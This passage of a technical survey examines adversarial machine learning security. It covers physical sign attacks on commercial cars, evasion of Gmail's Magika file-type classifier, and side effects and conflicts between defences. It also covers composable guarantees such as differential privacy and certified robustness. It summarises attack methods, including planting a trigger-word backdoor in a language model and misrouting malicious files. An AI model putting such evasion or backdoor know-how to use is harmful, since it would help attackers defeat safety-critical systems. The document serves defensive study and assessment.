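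The attack never worked in 28 of the 30 combinations and worked every time in the other two, both of which involved the same car's STOP-sign recognition. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers had reported for attacks transferred to other models.

The researchers found one possible reason in how the cars store signs. Three of the four car models stored a sign until they had driven past its position. Even when the researchers showed a sign for one second and then hid it for a minute, the car still registered it. An attack that hides a sign from such a car therefore has to work at every moment when the car could store the sign, while an attack that plants a false sign has to work only once.

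Suppose the approach contains $m$ such moments and an attack succeeds at each with probability $x$, independently. Then

$$\text{sign hidden: } x^m \qquad\qquad \text{false sign planted: } 1-(1-x)^m .$$

If $x$ is 50% and there are five moments, the attacker hides a sign in 3% of approaches and plants one in 97%. The same car is therefore like the strict version of the claims application when the attacker hides a sign, and like the lenient version when the attacker plants one.

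The contrast holds even without independence. An attack that always works in the nearer half of the approach and never in the farther half has a component score of 50%. With this pattern, a hiding attack would always fail, but a false-sign attack would always succeed.

Memory can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. An earlier paper proposed both a hiding attack and a false-sign attack. When the attacker knows the detector, the hiding attack's success rate on images is about three times that of the false-sign attack. Wang, Xie and colleagues estimate that, once memory is taken into account, the hiding attack succeeds in 45.1% of approaches and the false-sign attack in 87.6%.

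Memory can't fully explain the 28 failures, though. The one car without it resisted all six attacks, and the car that was fooled by two attacks had it. A simpler explanation for many of the failures is that signs designed to fool public detectors didn't fool the manufacturers' own detectors.

The conditions of the test may also have favoured the cars. For safety, the researchers drove at 5 mph on the roof of a car park, which gave the camera five times as long to store the sign as it would have at 25 mph. Three runs per combination are also very few, since zero successful attacks in three runs allows a true success rate of up to 63%. The attack counted as a success if the car failed to display the sign, but that failure might not lead to harm, because an attentive driver might see the sign and brake anyway.

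### Errors that last long enough to matter

False signs have since been more successful against commercial cars, as one would expect from the memory effect. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used pictures that most people don't take for traffic signs, and two commercial cars displayed the false sign in 97% of passes.

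However, a brief false detection is not enough to make a car brake. In a simulated driving system, the new pictures made the car stop unnecessarily in all ten runs, while three earlier attacks never did. One of those earlier attacks had fooled the detector YOLO v3 in 98.6% of 1,000 digitally composed still scenes, but that score did not reflect the attack's short range. It worked only within about 15 metres, compared with 30 metres for the new one, and the car passed the picture before it could react.

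*Dynamic Deception* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with simulated pedestrians whose clothes carried a pattern that detectors could mistake for a STOP sign. One pedestrian made the detector more likely to report a sign but never stopped the car in ten runs. Two pedestrians who each wore half the pattern and stood still didn't stop it either. When the two walked alongside the car and stayed in view, it came to a full stop in up to 50% of runs. Ten runs are too few to rule out an occasional stop for a single pedestrian, but movement made a large difference.

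Some designers write the required duration into the system's software. The simulated car in *AdROD* (2026), a study of defences for object detectors, starts to stop only after it has detected a sign in three images within a short time, two of them consecutive. At higher speeds the sign appears in fewer images, which can also weaken a defence, because one version of AdROD has to track the attacked sign for a while before its protection takes effect. The study also distinguishes a stop on or slightly beyond the line from a missed stop, which matters for risk because the two could cause very different amounts of damage.

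A car without a tracker is much less able to absorb an error. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) tested each attack ten times on small robot cars in which a neural network reads the camera image and sets the steering almost directly. Normally the steering deviated from its average by 0.018 on the software's scale. A quick attack on the pixels and false lane lines projected onto the track each raised this to 0.27, and a slower pixel attack raised it to 0.42.

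The errors therefore reached the wheels, but it is unknown whether they would have caused an accident, because the researchers measured neither collisions nor lane departures, as they acknowledge. Their digital attacks also assume an attacker who has already broken into the car's software. The network's robustness score is almost irrelevant against such an attacker, who could rewrite the steering commands without fooling the network. When the researchers did this, the deviation averaged 0.72.

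### A file-type classifier in front of Gmail's scanners

In the STOP-sign experiment, later components had several chances to make up for a missed detection. In Gmail's malware scanning, an early component has more influence over the later ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) describes how Gmail quickly checks a file for signatures of known malware, then uses classifiers to identify the file's type. Gmail then sends the file to a scanner specialised in that type, because running every advanced scanner on every attachment would be too slow and expensive.

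One of those classifiers is Magika, Google's open-source neural network, which identifies a file's type but doesn't judge whether the file is harmful. Mistaking a PDF for a Windows program may be harmless in isolation, but in Gmail it can send a malicious PDF to a scanner that looks for malicious Windows programs.

Nasr and colleagues could study the exact Magika model that Gmail used, because the published version had the same parameters. They first tested 1,130 files of 113 types without requiring the altered files to work. Changing five bytes misled Magika in 90% of cases. They then required altered files in seven common formats to stay valid. Reaching the same success rate took 13 bytes, and with no limit on the number of bytes the attack always succeeded.

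The 90% figure is for Magika alone. The researchers tested Gmail as a proof of concept with one malicious PDF, which they chose because popular antivirus scanners had not detected it. The file also had to get past conventional file-type checks and rules that depend on the file's name. With Google's permission, the researchers sent it to a second account of their own, and Gmail delivered it.

Their summary joins the two results in a single sentence, so a hurried reader could conclude that 90% of malware altered in this way gets through Gmail, but nobody measured that rate. The delivered file might also do no harm, because getting it past the other checks made it look less familiar to the recipient, who might not open it. Still, one delivery proves that the path exists and that the surrounding checks don't always block it.

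OBELISK, the three-layer research malware detector, has a similar weak point in its filtered versions, where an early model can clear a file so that it skips the slowest check. Both systems save time by letting one component's output determine how thoroughly the others check an input.

Gmail may still be safer with Magika, because a component that gives a skilled attacker a new way in can also help catch more ordinary malware. Google reports that better identification of file types allowed it to send 11% more files to its specialised scanners for malicious documents.

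### The defence, and what a changed byte costs

Google has since changed Gmail's model. Retraining the model and keeping the new version private helped only partly. When the researchers built an attack on one substitute model and transferred it to a retrained one, it succeeded 35% of the time with ten changed bytes, and training more substitutes brought the rate back up. Training the classifier on attacked files reduced its accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97% when the training attacks changed ten bytes, and to below 90% when they changed 15.

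The defence now in use scrambles a file's bytes with a secret key before the classifier reads them, which adds less than a microsecond per file. Nasr and colleagues tested it against an attacker with 512 substitute models, who misled the classifier 20% of the time by changing 50 bytes.

The fall from 90% to 20% is a real improvement, but the 90% figure is for an attacker who had a copy of the deployed model, and the 20% figure is for one who didn't know the key. Nasr and colleagues also found that an attacker who targets the deployed model directly can do better than one who relies on substitutes. Success still means a wrong file type, so 20% is not the share of malware that Gmail would deliver.

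The number of changed bytes is also a poor measure of how much effort an attack takes. Limits on the size of a change come from research on images, where a person may be looking at the same picture as the model and would notice a heavy alteration. Nobody reads the bytes of an attachment, so a malicious file with 1,000 changed bytes may look exactly like one with ten. The attacker only needs the file to still do its damage. Malware authors routinely encrypt or repackage their programs, which changes far more than 50 bytes.

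An attacker is more likely to be limited by expertise, computing time, the number of deliveries that can fail before somebody notices, and the work of getting past all the other checks than by the byte count. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that the byte count doesn't fully capture real-world effort, but they keep it because a small number shows how vulnerable the model is and because it helps to compare defences. It is reasonable for those purposes, but an assessor can't use it to work out how many attackers the defence would deter.

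### When surrounding components absorb or enlarge an error

The two experiments fit into one calculation. Let $e$ stand for each kind of error that an attack can cause in a component, for instance a sign missed at 40 metres or a sign missed at 20 metres. If the harm happens only after such an error, then for one attempt

$$P(\text{harm})=\sum_{e}P(e)\,P(\text{harm}\mid e).$$

A component score measures how often the component is fooled, but not whether its errors lead to harm. Most of the errors caused by the original STOP-sign attacks were of a kind that led to almost no violations. The redesigned attacks caused more errors at distances where the car couldn't recover.

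The second factor can be worked out for a component that routes cases, as Magika does. Suppose the insurer has a specialist who catches 90% of staged accidents, and uses its damage-photo classifier to decide which claims the specialist sees. Fraudsters fool the classifier in 20% of attempts, and those claims go to a general reviewer instead. If the general reviewer catches 30% of them, the insurer pays

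$$0.80\times0.10+0.20\times0.70=22\%$$

of the fraudulent claims, compared with 10% if the classifier made no mistakes. If the general reviewer catches 85%, the figure is only 11%. The classifier's errors cost the insurer twelve percentage points in one case and one point in the other.

In general, the added harm is the share of misrouted cases multiplied by the difference between the two reviewers' failure rates. Nasr and colleagues measured the misrouting for Gmail, but it is not publicly known how much worse the wrong scanner is at catching each type of malware.

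An attack's success rate against a whole application can exceed its average per-image success rate against one component, even if later components only remove errors. An assessor therefore cannot treat that average as a cautious upper limit. In the STOP-sign tests, the attack on YOLO v5 with both changes succeeded in 62.3% of cases at the component level, but the car ran the sign in all ten runs at 35 mph. The rates differ because the component score counted images and the driving test counted approaches, and one well-timed series of errors was enough to make the car run the sign.

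A success rate is a valid upper limit on harm only if it counts complete attempts, covers the attacks that the application will face, and belongs to a component that every route to the harm passes through. Magika fails the last condition because a malicious PDF can reach the right scanner and still go undetected. Checking that condition requires a system-level threat analysis to map the routes.

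## How one defence changes the measures for other attacks

When the insurer retrains its damage-photo classifier to resist edited photographs, the classifier's old scores for other attacks may no longer be accurate. Researchers have measured some of these side effects, and a few have tested several defences together.

### Adversarial training and privacy

Adversarial training can make it easier to find out whose data a model learned from. In *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) ran membership-inference attacks on models trained with six defences against evasion, each tested separately. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 for an undefended model and three kinds of adversarial training, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value. Random guesses about membership are right 50% of the time.

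| Training | Accuracy under attack, training images | Accuracy under attack, new images | Membership inference correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 0% | 57.43% |
| Only on altered images, strict limit | 96.08% | 46.61% | 75.67% |
| Only on altered images, soft limit | 40.56% | 25.92% | 67.16% |
| Penalty if an alteration shifts the output | 76.06% | 46.50% | 67.08% |

Adversarial training teaches a model to give the same answer when a training image is altered, but this carries over only partly to new images. An attacker can therefore test whether an image was in the training set by altering it and watching the model's confidence. Even a crude version should work, in which the attacker guesses that an image was in the training set whenever the model still labels the altered image correctly. Under the strict limit, this rule would be right for 96.08% of training images and 53.39%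 of other images, or about 75% overall.

A buyer can't tell from robust accuracy how large this leak is. Training under the strict limit gives 46.61% robust accuracy on new images and training with the penalty gives 46.50%, but membership inference is right 75.67% of the time against the first model and 67.08% against the second.

The defence can also change which attack works best. On pictures of clothing, a simple attack that uses the model's confidence in the original image was right 57.12% of the time against the undefended model and 58.32% against the model trained under the strict limit. The attack that alters the image first went from nearly useless against the undefended model, at 50.95%, to 64.49% against the defended one. An assessor who reused only the simple attack would find almost no added leak.

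Song and colleagues measure the leak by the attacker's advantage, which is twice the amount by which the attack's accuracy exceeds 50%. On CIFAR-10 it rose from 14.86% to 51.34%, a factor of about 3.5. The largest rise was by a factor of 4.5, on a dataset of face photographs. These figures favour the attacker somewhat, because the researchers used the confidence threshold that gave the best result, which a real attacker would have to estimate.

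The 2019 figures are averages over many records, so they may understate the danger to some individuals. *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* (2020) warns that earlier tests may severely underestimate privacy risks, partly because they reported only such averages.

### Which defences help which attacks

*SoK: Unintended Interactions among Machine Learning Defenses and Risks* (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2024) surveys published side effects of seven kinds of defence, five of which are in the table. Outlier removal discards unusual training records. Differential privacy adds noise during training to limit any one record's influence. Group fairness training aims to make a model treat groups of people alike, and explanations show users which parts of an input affected the model's output. The privacy attacks include reconstructing training records, inferring a sensitive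 attribute such as race, and inferring a property of the whole training set, such as the share of women.

| Defence | Attacks it tends to make easier | Attacks it tends to make harder |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Membership inference, data reconstruction, inference about the whole training set, model extraction | Evasion |
| Outlier removal | Membership inference, attribute inference | Poisoning, evasion |
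| Differential privacy | Evasion | Membership inference, data reconstruction, attribute inference |
| Group fairness | Evasion, poisoning, membership inference | Attribute inference |
| Explanations | Evasion, poisoning, extraction, membership, data reconstruction and attribute inference | None reported |

Several entries have exceptions. For example, some settings of differential privacy have produced models that resist evasion, and an attacker who knows how the developers enforced fairness may find attribute inference easier.

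Duddu, Szyller and Asokan conjecture that overfitting and memorisation explain the pattern. A model overfits when it does much better on its training data than on new data. It memorises a record when it gets that record right only because the record was in the training data:

$$\mathrm{mem}(i)=P(\text{correct on } i \mid i \text{ in training data})-P(\text{correct on } i \mid i \text{ left out})$$

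Removing outliers from the training data can make other records easier targets for membership inference. Models tend to memorise outliers, which makes those records easy targets for the attack. When developers remove the outliers and retrain, the new model memorises other records instead.

To predict untested side effects of a defence, Duddu, Szyller and Asokan list factors connected with overfitting and memorisation, such as the size of the model and how differently it behaves on training data and new data. If a defence raises a factor that benefits an attack, the defence should help the attack. The factors often give conflicting predictions. Adversarial training and membership inference share six factors, of which four suggest that adversarial training should make the attack harder and two that it should make it easier. It in fact makes the attack easier, which is the best-known side effect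 of this kind, so going with the majority of factors would give the wrong answer. The framework gives the right one only because an expert judges that the difference in behaviour between training data and new data matters most. Because it relies on such judgements, the framework is useful for deciding which side effects to test but is a weak basis for quantifying them.

The researchers tested two new predictions on census records. They expected fairness training to hinder data reconstruction. With ten input attributes, the attacker's reconstruction error rose from 0.85 to 0.95, but with 20 or 30 it did not change meaningfully. The fair model was also less accurate, at 77.96% compared with 84.40% without fairness training.

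They also predicted that explanations would reveal properties of the training set. An attacker who saw only the explanations tried to tell whether women made up 50% or 10% of the training data. With one explanation method, the attacker was right 47.57% of the time for the smallest model and 69.90% for the largest. The effect of the number of attributes was less clear. Accuracy fell from 81.07% with 15 attributes to 50.43% with 35, but the largest model, where it was 69.90%, used all 42. The explanations do leak this information, but the researchers did not test how much they add for an attacker who can already see the model's predictions.

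### Side effects that depend on the size of the attack

Even knowing whether a defence strengthens or weakens another attack may not be enough. In *AMULET*, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) present a software library for measuring how a defence affects attacks it was not designed to stop. In one experiment, they planted a backdoor in a three-billion-parameter language model while training it to classify the sentiment of short texts. They inserted a trigger word into some of the 67,349 training texts and gave those texts the attacker's chosen label. They then repeated the training with differential privacy, at a strict and a looser setting.

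| Poisoned texts | Backdoor success, no defence | Strict privacy | Looser privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.4% | 1.3% | 2.4% |
| 67 | 98.9% | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 50.2% | 54.7% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 98.6% | 97.3% |

Differentially private training would appear to stop backdoors in a test with only 67 poisoned texts, but to do almost nothing in a test with only 3,367. It limits the influence of each text, but thousands of texts that all teach the same trigger can still have a large influence together. A filter designed to remove such triggers did much better, keeping the attack's success rate at about 8% for every number of poisoned texts tested.

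Experiments with the library also measured how adversarial training affects model extraction, but the choice of score makes the result hard to interpret. On a set of face photographs, the stolen copy agreed with the original 88% of the time under weak adversarial training and almost 100% under the strongest. But the original's accuracy fell from 81% to 66%, so the attacker got a more faithful copy of a less accurate model. It is also unclear whether the defence made copying easier than no defence, because in a separate experiment on the same photographs, copies of undefended models agreed with the originals about 95% of the time, more than under weak adversarial training.

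Waheed and colleagues could not determine whether adversarial training affects attribute inference. The attack's success rose by about two points on census data and changed inconsistently on face photographs. They conclude that the strength and direction of side effects vary greatly with the dataset, the model and the settings.

### Predicting which defences conflict

These experiments each involve one defence, but defences used together can also weaken each other. Many watermarks are deliberate backdoors. The owner trains a model to give a strange answer to a secret input, so that a stolen copy will give the same answer and reveal where it came from. A defence that removes backdoors may remove the watermark too.

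*Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) turns this reasoning into a short procedure called Def\Con. It takes two defences in the order developers apply them and checks whether both act at the same stage (before, during or after training).

- At the same stage, they conflict if the later defence changes the whole model or all the training data, because it will overwrite the earlier one's work.
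- At different stages, they conflict if the earlier defence relies on a weakness that the later one reduces.

In all other cases, Def\Con predicts that the two defences will work together. The researchers compared it with a simpler rule, which assumes that defences combine well if they act at different stages and badly if they don't. They scored both by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on pairs that work together and the accuracy on pairs that conflict, so guessing would score 50%. On eight pairs from earlier studies, Def\Con scored 90% and the simpler rule 40%. On 30 previously untested pairs, the scores were 86% and 36%. The new pairs are better evidence because the researchers had used earlier studies to refine Def\Con.

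The survey also contains plenty of evidence that defences can coexist. Differential privacy often reduces the effect of poisoned data, at least when there is little of it. Watermarks can survive adversarial training if the owner builds them with larger changes than the training guards against. One kind of data watermark even survived differential privacy, although there were theoretical reasons to expect otherwise.

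Def\Con takes almost no computation, which makes it useful for drawing up a shortlist of defence combinations. But it only indicates whether defences are compatible, and it ignores any loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs. An insurer that used it to check two defences still wouldn't know the attack success rate with both in place.

### Testing defences together

Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues (2026) built Landseer, a system that automatically runs combinations of defences. They started with 35 published defences and got 14 (40%) to work. Of the others, 11 had no public code, four were for tabular data rather than images, and six had faults the researchers could not repair. They put 11 of the working defences into Landseer and ran more than 700 combinations on CIFAR-10 with one small neural network.

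Of the 15 pairs compared with earlier findings, eight conflicted, meaning that at least one score got worse by more than a set threshold. Four of the seven that did not conflict included explanations, which leave the model unchanged. The other three combined a defence against outliers with differential privacy or fingerprinting, a way to recognise a stolen model by its behaviour.

Landseer's results agreed with at least one earlier study on 13 of the 15 pairs. It found a conflict between adversarial training and fingerprinting, which earlier researchers had found compatible. Those researchers had reported only whether the fingerprint still worked, not the model's robustness to evasion. Def\Con wrongly predicted no conflict for one pair, adversarial training followed by pruning, which removes parts of a trained model to get rid of backdoors. Its designers found a conflict in their experiments,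 as did Landseer.

The stage at which a defence acts can matter as much as its purpose. Removing outliers from the data before adversarial training improved the scores for both defences, whereas pruning after adversarial training caused a conflict. Combining two defences against evasion, one during training and one afterwards, gave much better robustness than either did alone.

The order of defences can also matter, sometimes only when a third defence is present. When the developers used only outlier removal and a watermark, both before training, the order made no difference. Once they added adversarial training or pruning, removing outliers first worked better, presumably because a filter that runs after watermarking can flag watermarked images as outliers.

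Results for larger sets are harder to interpret. In one combination of five defences, adding a fingerprint check greatly improved robustness to evasion, even though fingerprinting isn't supposed to change the model. Some of that improvement may be random variation between training runs. The privacy setting was also very loose, with a budget of 50 compared with 1 and 8 in the backdoor experiment, so defences that worked alongside differential privacy might conflict with it at a stricter setting. Because Sharma and colleagues report mainly whether scores rose or fell, nobody can use their results to calculate risk.

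### What tests of single defences leave open

Suppose the insurer is considering adversarial training and private training for its damage-photo classifier. It tests each defence alone and then both together, with these invented results:

| Configuration | Evasion success | Membership inference correct |
|---|---|---|
| Neither defence | 20% | 55% |
| Adversarial training only | 8% | 70% |
| Private training only | 24% | 51% |
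| Both | 15% | 58% |

Before testing both together, the insurer might have hoped to keep the best score in each column, 8% and 51%. A more careful estimate would add the two defences' separate effects. Adversarial training lowers evasion success by 12 points and private training raises it by four, which suggests 12% for the pair. The same method gives 66% for membership inference. Both estimates are wrong, one too optimistic and the other too pessimistic. If $s$ is a score and $A$ and $B$ are the defences, the error is the interaction

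$$I_{AB}=s(A,B)-s(A)-s(B)+s(\text{neither}),$$

which is three points for evasion and minus eight for membership inference. The formula includes $s(A,B)$, so the insurer can't work out the interaction without testing the two defences together.

Ten optional defences, each either on or off, have $2^{10}=1{,}024$ configurations, which would take nearly three years to test on a single machine at one day each. If defences interacted only in pairs, the insurer could estimate every score from 56 tests: one with no defences, ten with a single defence and 45 with a pair. Landseer's results on order suggest that these estimates would be unreliable. If each defence could be off or at one of three strengths, there would be more than a million configurations.

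But the insurer will deploy only one of them. It could use Def\Con to discard combinations that are likely to conflict, then test the few serious candidates with all their defences switched on. Testing three candidates against five attacks would take 15 tests, each at several attack strengths. Whenever the insurer changed a defence in its chosen configuration, it would have to repeat that configuration's five tests.

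## Guarantees that do combine

For some measures, a theorem gives the joint figure for combined components from their individual figures, without a new test. The best example is differential privacy, which can protect training data and limit how much anyone learns about one person from published results.

*Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) gives the example of an employer that pays for its staff's healthcare and can see how many employees are receiving cancer treatment. A single count identifies nobody, but if the count rises by one on the day a new employee starts, the employer can guess who is ill. Two counts that are harmless separately can reveal private information together, so a useful measure of privacy has to cover combinations.

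### Why privacy losses add up

The usual remedy is to add random noise to each figure before publishing it. A randomised procedure $M$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for every two datasets $x$ and $x'$ that are identical except that one contains an extra person's record, and for every set $S$ of possible results,

$$P[M(x)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,P[M(x')\in S].$$

The inequality must hold whichever dataset has the extra record. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means more privacy, and when $\varepsilon$ is zero the result doesn't depend on the data.

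Suppose the insurer publishes one statistic with $\varepsilon=1$ and then another with $\varepsilon=0.5$, and chooses the second after seeing the first. Call the procedures $M_1$ and $M_2$. For any pair of results $y_1$ and $y_2$,

$$P[M_1(x)=y_1]\,P[M_2(x,y_1)=y_2]\le e^{1}P[M_1(x')=y_1]\cdot e^{0.5}P[M_2(x',y_1)=y_2].$$

The left side is the probability of publishing both results from $x$, and the right side is $e^{1.5}$ times the probability of publishing both from $x'$. Summing over all the pairs in a set $S$ gives the definition again, with $\varepsilon=1.5$. (For continuous results, densities replace the probabilities of single values.) In general, "the privacy parameters simply add up" (*Probabilistic Couplings for Probabilistic Reasoning*, 2017).

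The total $\varepsilon$ limits what an attacker can achieve. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013) treats the attacker as running a statistical test to tell $x$ from $x'$. With $\varepsilon=1.5$, the true-positive rate of a membership-inference attack can be at most $e^{1.5}$, or about 4.5, times its false-positive rate. An attacker who mistakes 0.1% of non-members for members can correctly identify at most 0.45% of members.

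The guarantee also limits the harm that including a person's record can cause. *APEx* (2017) states a second theorem, that further processing of a private result can't weaken its guarantee as long as the processing doesn't use the raw data. So if a customer would have a 1% chance of losing a job because of the two statistics when her record is left out, including it can raise that chance to at most 4.5%. The success rates in the earlier examples don't support a limit like this.

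The losses can be added because of how the guarantee is defined. Its inequality holds for every set of results, so it covers every attacker, including one with unlimited computing power or inside knowledge about the customer. All losses have the same unit, the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, and the composition theorem gives their total. An attack success rate, by contrast, covers only the attacks that somebody tried and is measured in whatever unit the testers chose, and two such rates don't determine a joint rate.

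The only independence the proof assumes is between the noise in the two releases, which the insurer generates itself. If the insurer added the same noise to two counts, anybody could subtract one from the other and get the exact difference. Multiplying success rates, by contrast, assumes that failures are independent, and attackers can influence failures.

Keeping the total loss fixed makes each result less accurate as the number of results grows. Steinke shows that to publish $k$ counts with a total loss of $\varepsilon$, the standard method adds noise with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,k/\varepsilon$ to each. At $\varepsilon=1$, that is about 1.4 for a single count and 141 for each of a hundred counts. Steinke also proves that simple addition can't be improved under this definition. But the loss reaches the limit only when all $k$ noise terms are positive, which happens with probability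 $2^{-k}$. A looser definition ignores events below a small probability $\delta$, which allows tighter bounds. For a hundred releases at $\varepsilon=0.1$, simple addition gives a total loss of 10, while the "advanced" composition theorem gives about 6.3 with a $\delta$ of one in a million.

### Distances through a pipeline

Certified radii can combine too. Suppose the insurer's software doubles the contrast of each photograph before the damage-photo classifier receives it. This step, $g$, at most doubles the distance between any two photographs. If the classifier $f$ has a certified radius of 0.5 at the processed photograph $g(x)$, then

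$$\|x'-x\|\le 0.25\;\Rightarrow\;\|g(x')-g(x)\|\le 0.5\;\Rightarrow\;f(g(x'))=f(g(x)).$$

The two components together therefore have a certified radius of at least 0.25. The factor of 2 is called a Lipschitz constant. When several steps follow one another, their constants multiply, and the radius shrinks by the product:

| Steps before the classifier | Each step's factor is 1 | 1.1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
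| 1 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.016 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.0005 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.0000005 |

These bounds are safe but can be far too pessimistic. For example, if one step stretches a picture's data by 2 in one direction and halves it in another, and the next step does the reverse, each step has a factor of 2 and the product is 4. But the two steps cancel out, so the true factor is 1.

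The same thing happens inside a neural network, which is a chain of layers. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten years of work on networks that avoid the problem by keeping every layer's factor at or below 1, so the product can't grow. Certifying an input then takes one run of the network, because the certified radius (for $\ell_2$ distances) is the gap between the two highest class scores divided by $\sqrt{2}$ times the network's factor. Without a known factor, the gap doesn't show how much change the network can withstand. In one example, an ordinary network's gap of 10.2 fell to zero when the image moved by about 0.07, while a network built from such layers had a certified radius of 0.24 at the same image.

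Many components have no finite factor. Under its approval limit, the insurer pays a claim for 1,999.99 euros automatically but sends one for 2,000.01 euros to a human, so an arbitrarily small change in the input can change the outcome completely. Standard attention layers, which most language models rely on, have no finite factor either. Brau and colleagues know of no model of this type with certificates comparable to those of image networks.

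*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) attempts something similar for whole applications built on language models. It lists each certificate's assumptions, such as a reliable judge of whether two texts are paraphrases. Software has checked the proofs for several separate certificates, but the card that would combine them into one verdict is so far only a specification. Listing the assumptions is useful because the application's owner can tell which certificates no longer hold if an attacker can fool the paraphrase judge, although the attacker can tell too.

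### Does a certificate make a model secure?

*Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) argues that certified robustness does not yet imply model security. An earlier defense of certification, *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023), contains many of the best counterarguments.

Cullen and colleagues point out that altered inputs can have certificates too. If a fraudster has changed a photograph enough to get the wrong label, every photograph close to the altered one may get the same wrong label, and the altered photograph will then have a valid certificate. A certificate therefore doesn't show whether a photograph has been altered.

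Mangal and colleagues prove that this can't happen if the fraudster stays within the certified distance. Suppose a photograph arrives with a certified radius of 0.25, and the fraudster changed it by at most 0.25. The original then lies inside the certified region, so it has the same label, and the change achieved nothing. The proof is correct, but the insurer never sees the original and can't check how much the fraudster changed it. Whether the proof helps therefore depends on what limits the size of the fraudster's changes.

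A stable answer can also be wrong. If the classifier mistakes a shadow for a dent, the certificate guarantees that it will keep making the mistake when somebody alters the photograph slightly. Researchers therefore report verified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly and certifies. Mangal and colleagues prove that no attack within the limit can push accuracy below this share, provided that inputs with different correct labels are far enough apart. This guarantee is much stronger than robust accuracy against a list of attacks, which can fall whenever somebody extends the list. But it assumes that attackers start from the same mix of photographs as the test, whereas a fraudster can start from whichever photograph is easiest to exploit.

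The choice of distance is a more serious weakness. A certificate covers only changes below a limit in one norm, and a change that is tiny in another norm can exceed that limit. For a photograph with 224 by 224 pixels and three colours, raising every value by one brightness level out of 255 is an $\ell_2$ change of about 1.5, six times the pipeline's certified radius of 0.25. The certificate doesn't cover this change, even though nobody would notice it. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have often objected to such narrow limits on the attacker. They reply that resisting small changes is a minimum requirement for security, and that researchers have adapted the same methods to rotations and other transformations. That seems a good reason to continue the research, but it doesn't help an insurer whose certificate covers only the $\ell_2$ distance.

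Certificates can help attackers. Someone who knows an input's certified radius can skip searching inside it and look for inputs with small radii. The insurer could keep the radii secret, but a fraudster with a copy of the classifier could calculate them. If the insurer sends every photograph without a certificate to a human, attackers could flood the reviewers with photographs that fail the check, a risk that Mangal and colleagues acknowledge.

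Certificates against evasion don't cover backdoors or model theft either. This isn't a flaw in the proofs, but a buyer who hears "guaranteed" may expect more than the theorem provides. Cullen and colleagues warn that such expectations could create security risks.

Buyers also lack clear criteria for comparing certification schemes. One common score for randomised smoothing, a method that certifies a prediction by classifying many noisy copies of the input, is the average certified radius. A model with a radius of 2 on half the inputs and 0 on the rest has the same average as one with a radius of 1 everywhere. In *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) reached a record average on CIFAR-10 without training for robustness on the full range of data. They recommend that researchers using randomised smoothing stop using this score.

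A robustness guarantee can fail even when its theorem is correct, if the program that applies the theorem has a bug. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) took an ordinary model for recognising handwritten digits and repeatedly halved the weights in one layer while doubling those in the next. This hardly affects the model's true sensitivity, but a bug in a published certifier made it calculate a distance factor that was far too small. The certifier reported that the model was both correct and robust on 98.42% of 10,000 test images, at a radius of 1.58. Attacks within that radius then succeeded on 8,682 of the certified images, so the model can have been robust on at most about 13% of the test images.

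Their remedy was a new certifier with a computer-checked proof that its code implements the mathematics, although some rounding problems in the model itself remain. This answers the objection about faulty code as well as can reasonably be expected, but it doesn't show whether a robust model makes the larger application secure, a question Mangal and colleagues themselves call "relatively unexplored".

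### Interfaces that match

Guarantees combine when their designers designed them to and each guarantee supplies what the next one assumes. The contrast example meets this condition because $g$ limits distances between processed photographs, and the classifier's certificate covers those distances in the same norm.

A rule for combining differential privacy guarantees can fail when the definition of privacy changes slightly. If two releases use separate groups of people, the total privacy loss is the larger of the two parameters rather than their sum, because each person affects only one release. *Composition in Differential Privacy for General Granularity Notions (Long Version)* (2023) explains that this rule fails under a variant that compares datasets in which one record has been replaced instead of added or removed. Under the variant, publishing the exact number of records causes no privacy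 loss, since replacing a record doesn't change the total. But if the insurer splits its customers into smokers and non-smokers and publishes the exact size of each group, replacing a smoker with a non-smoker changes both figures. The perfect guarantee that each procedure had for a whole dataset therefore doesn't hold for the groups.

*GenOS* (Priami, 2026) works out the condition for software in which a language model writes program code. Each stage has a limit on how much its output can vary when its input is replaced with an equivalent one, such as a reworded prompt. If neighbouring stages use the same definition of "equivalent", their limits add. Stages with limits of 2% and 3% can then together change the probability of a final outcome by at most five percentage points, as long as the outcome doesn't depend on differences that the definition ignores. In one of Priami's examples, one program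 sorts a copy of a list and another overwrites the original. The two are equivalent if the definition considers only the sorted list, but a limit certified under that definition is useless to a later stage that needs the original list intact.

Other certificates limit errors only on average across many inputs. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) offers one of this kind that takes less computation. The contrast calculation needs a radius for the particular photograph, so it can't use this certificate. The certificate also holds only if new inputs resemble the ones used to set it up, and fraudsters have a strong incentive to submit inputs that don't.

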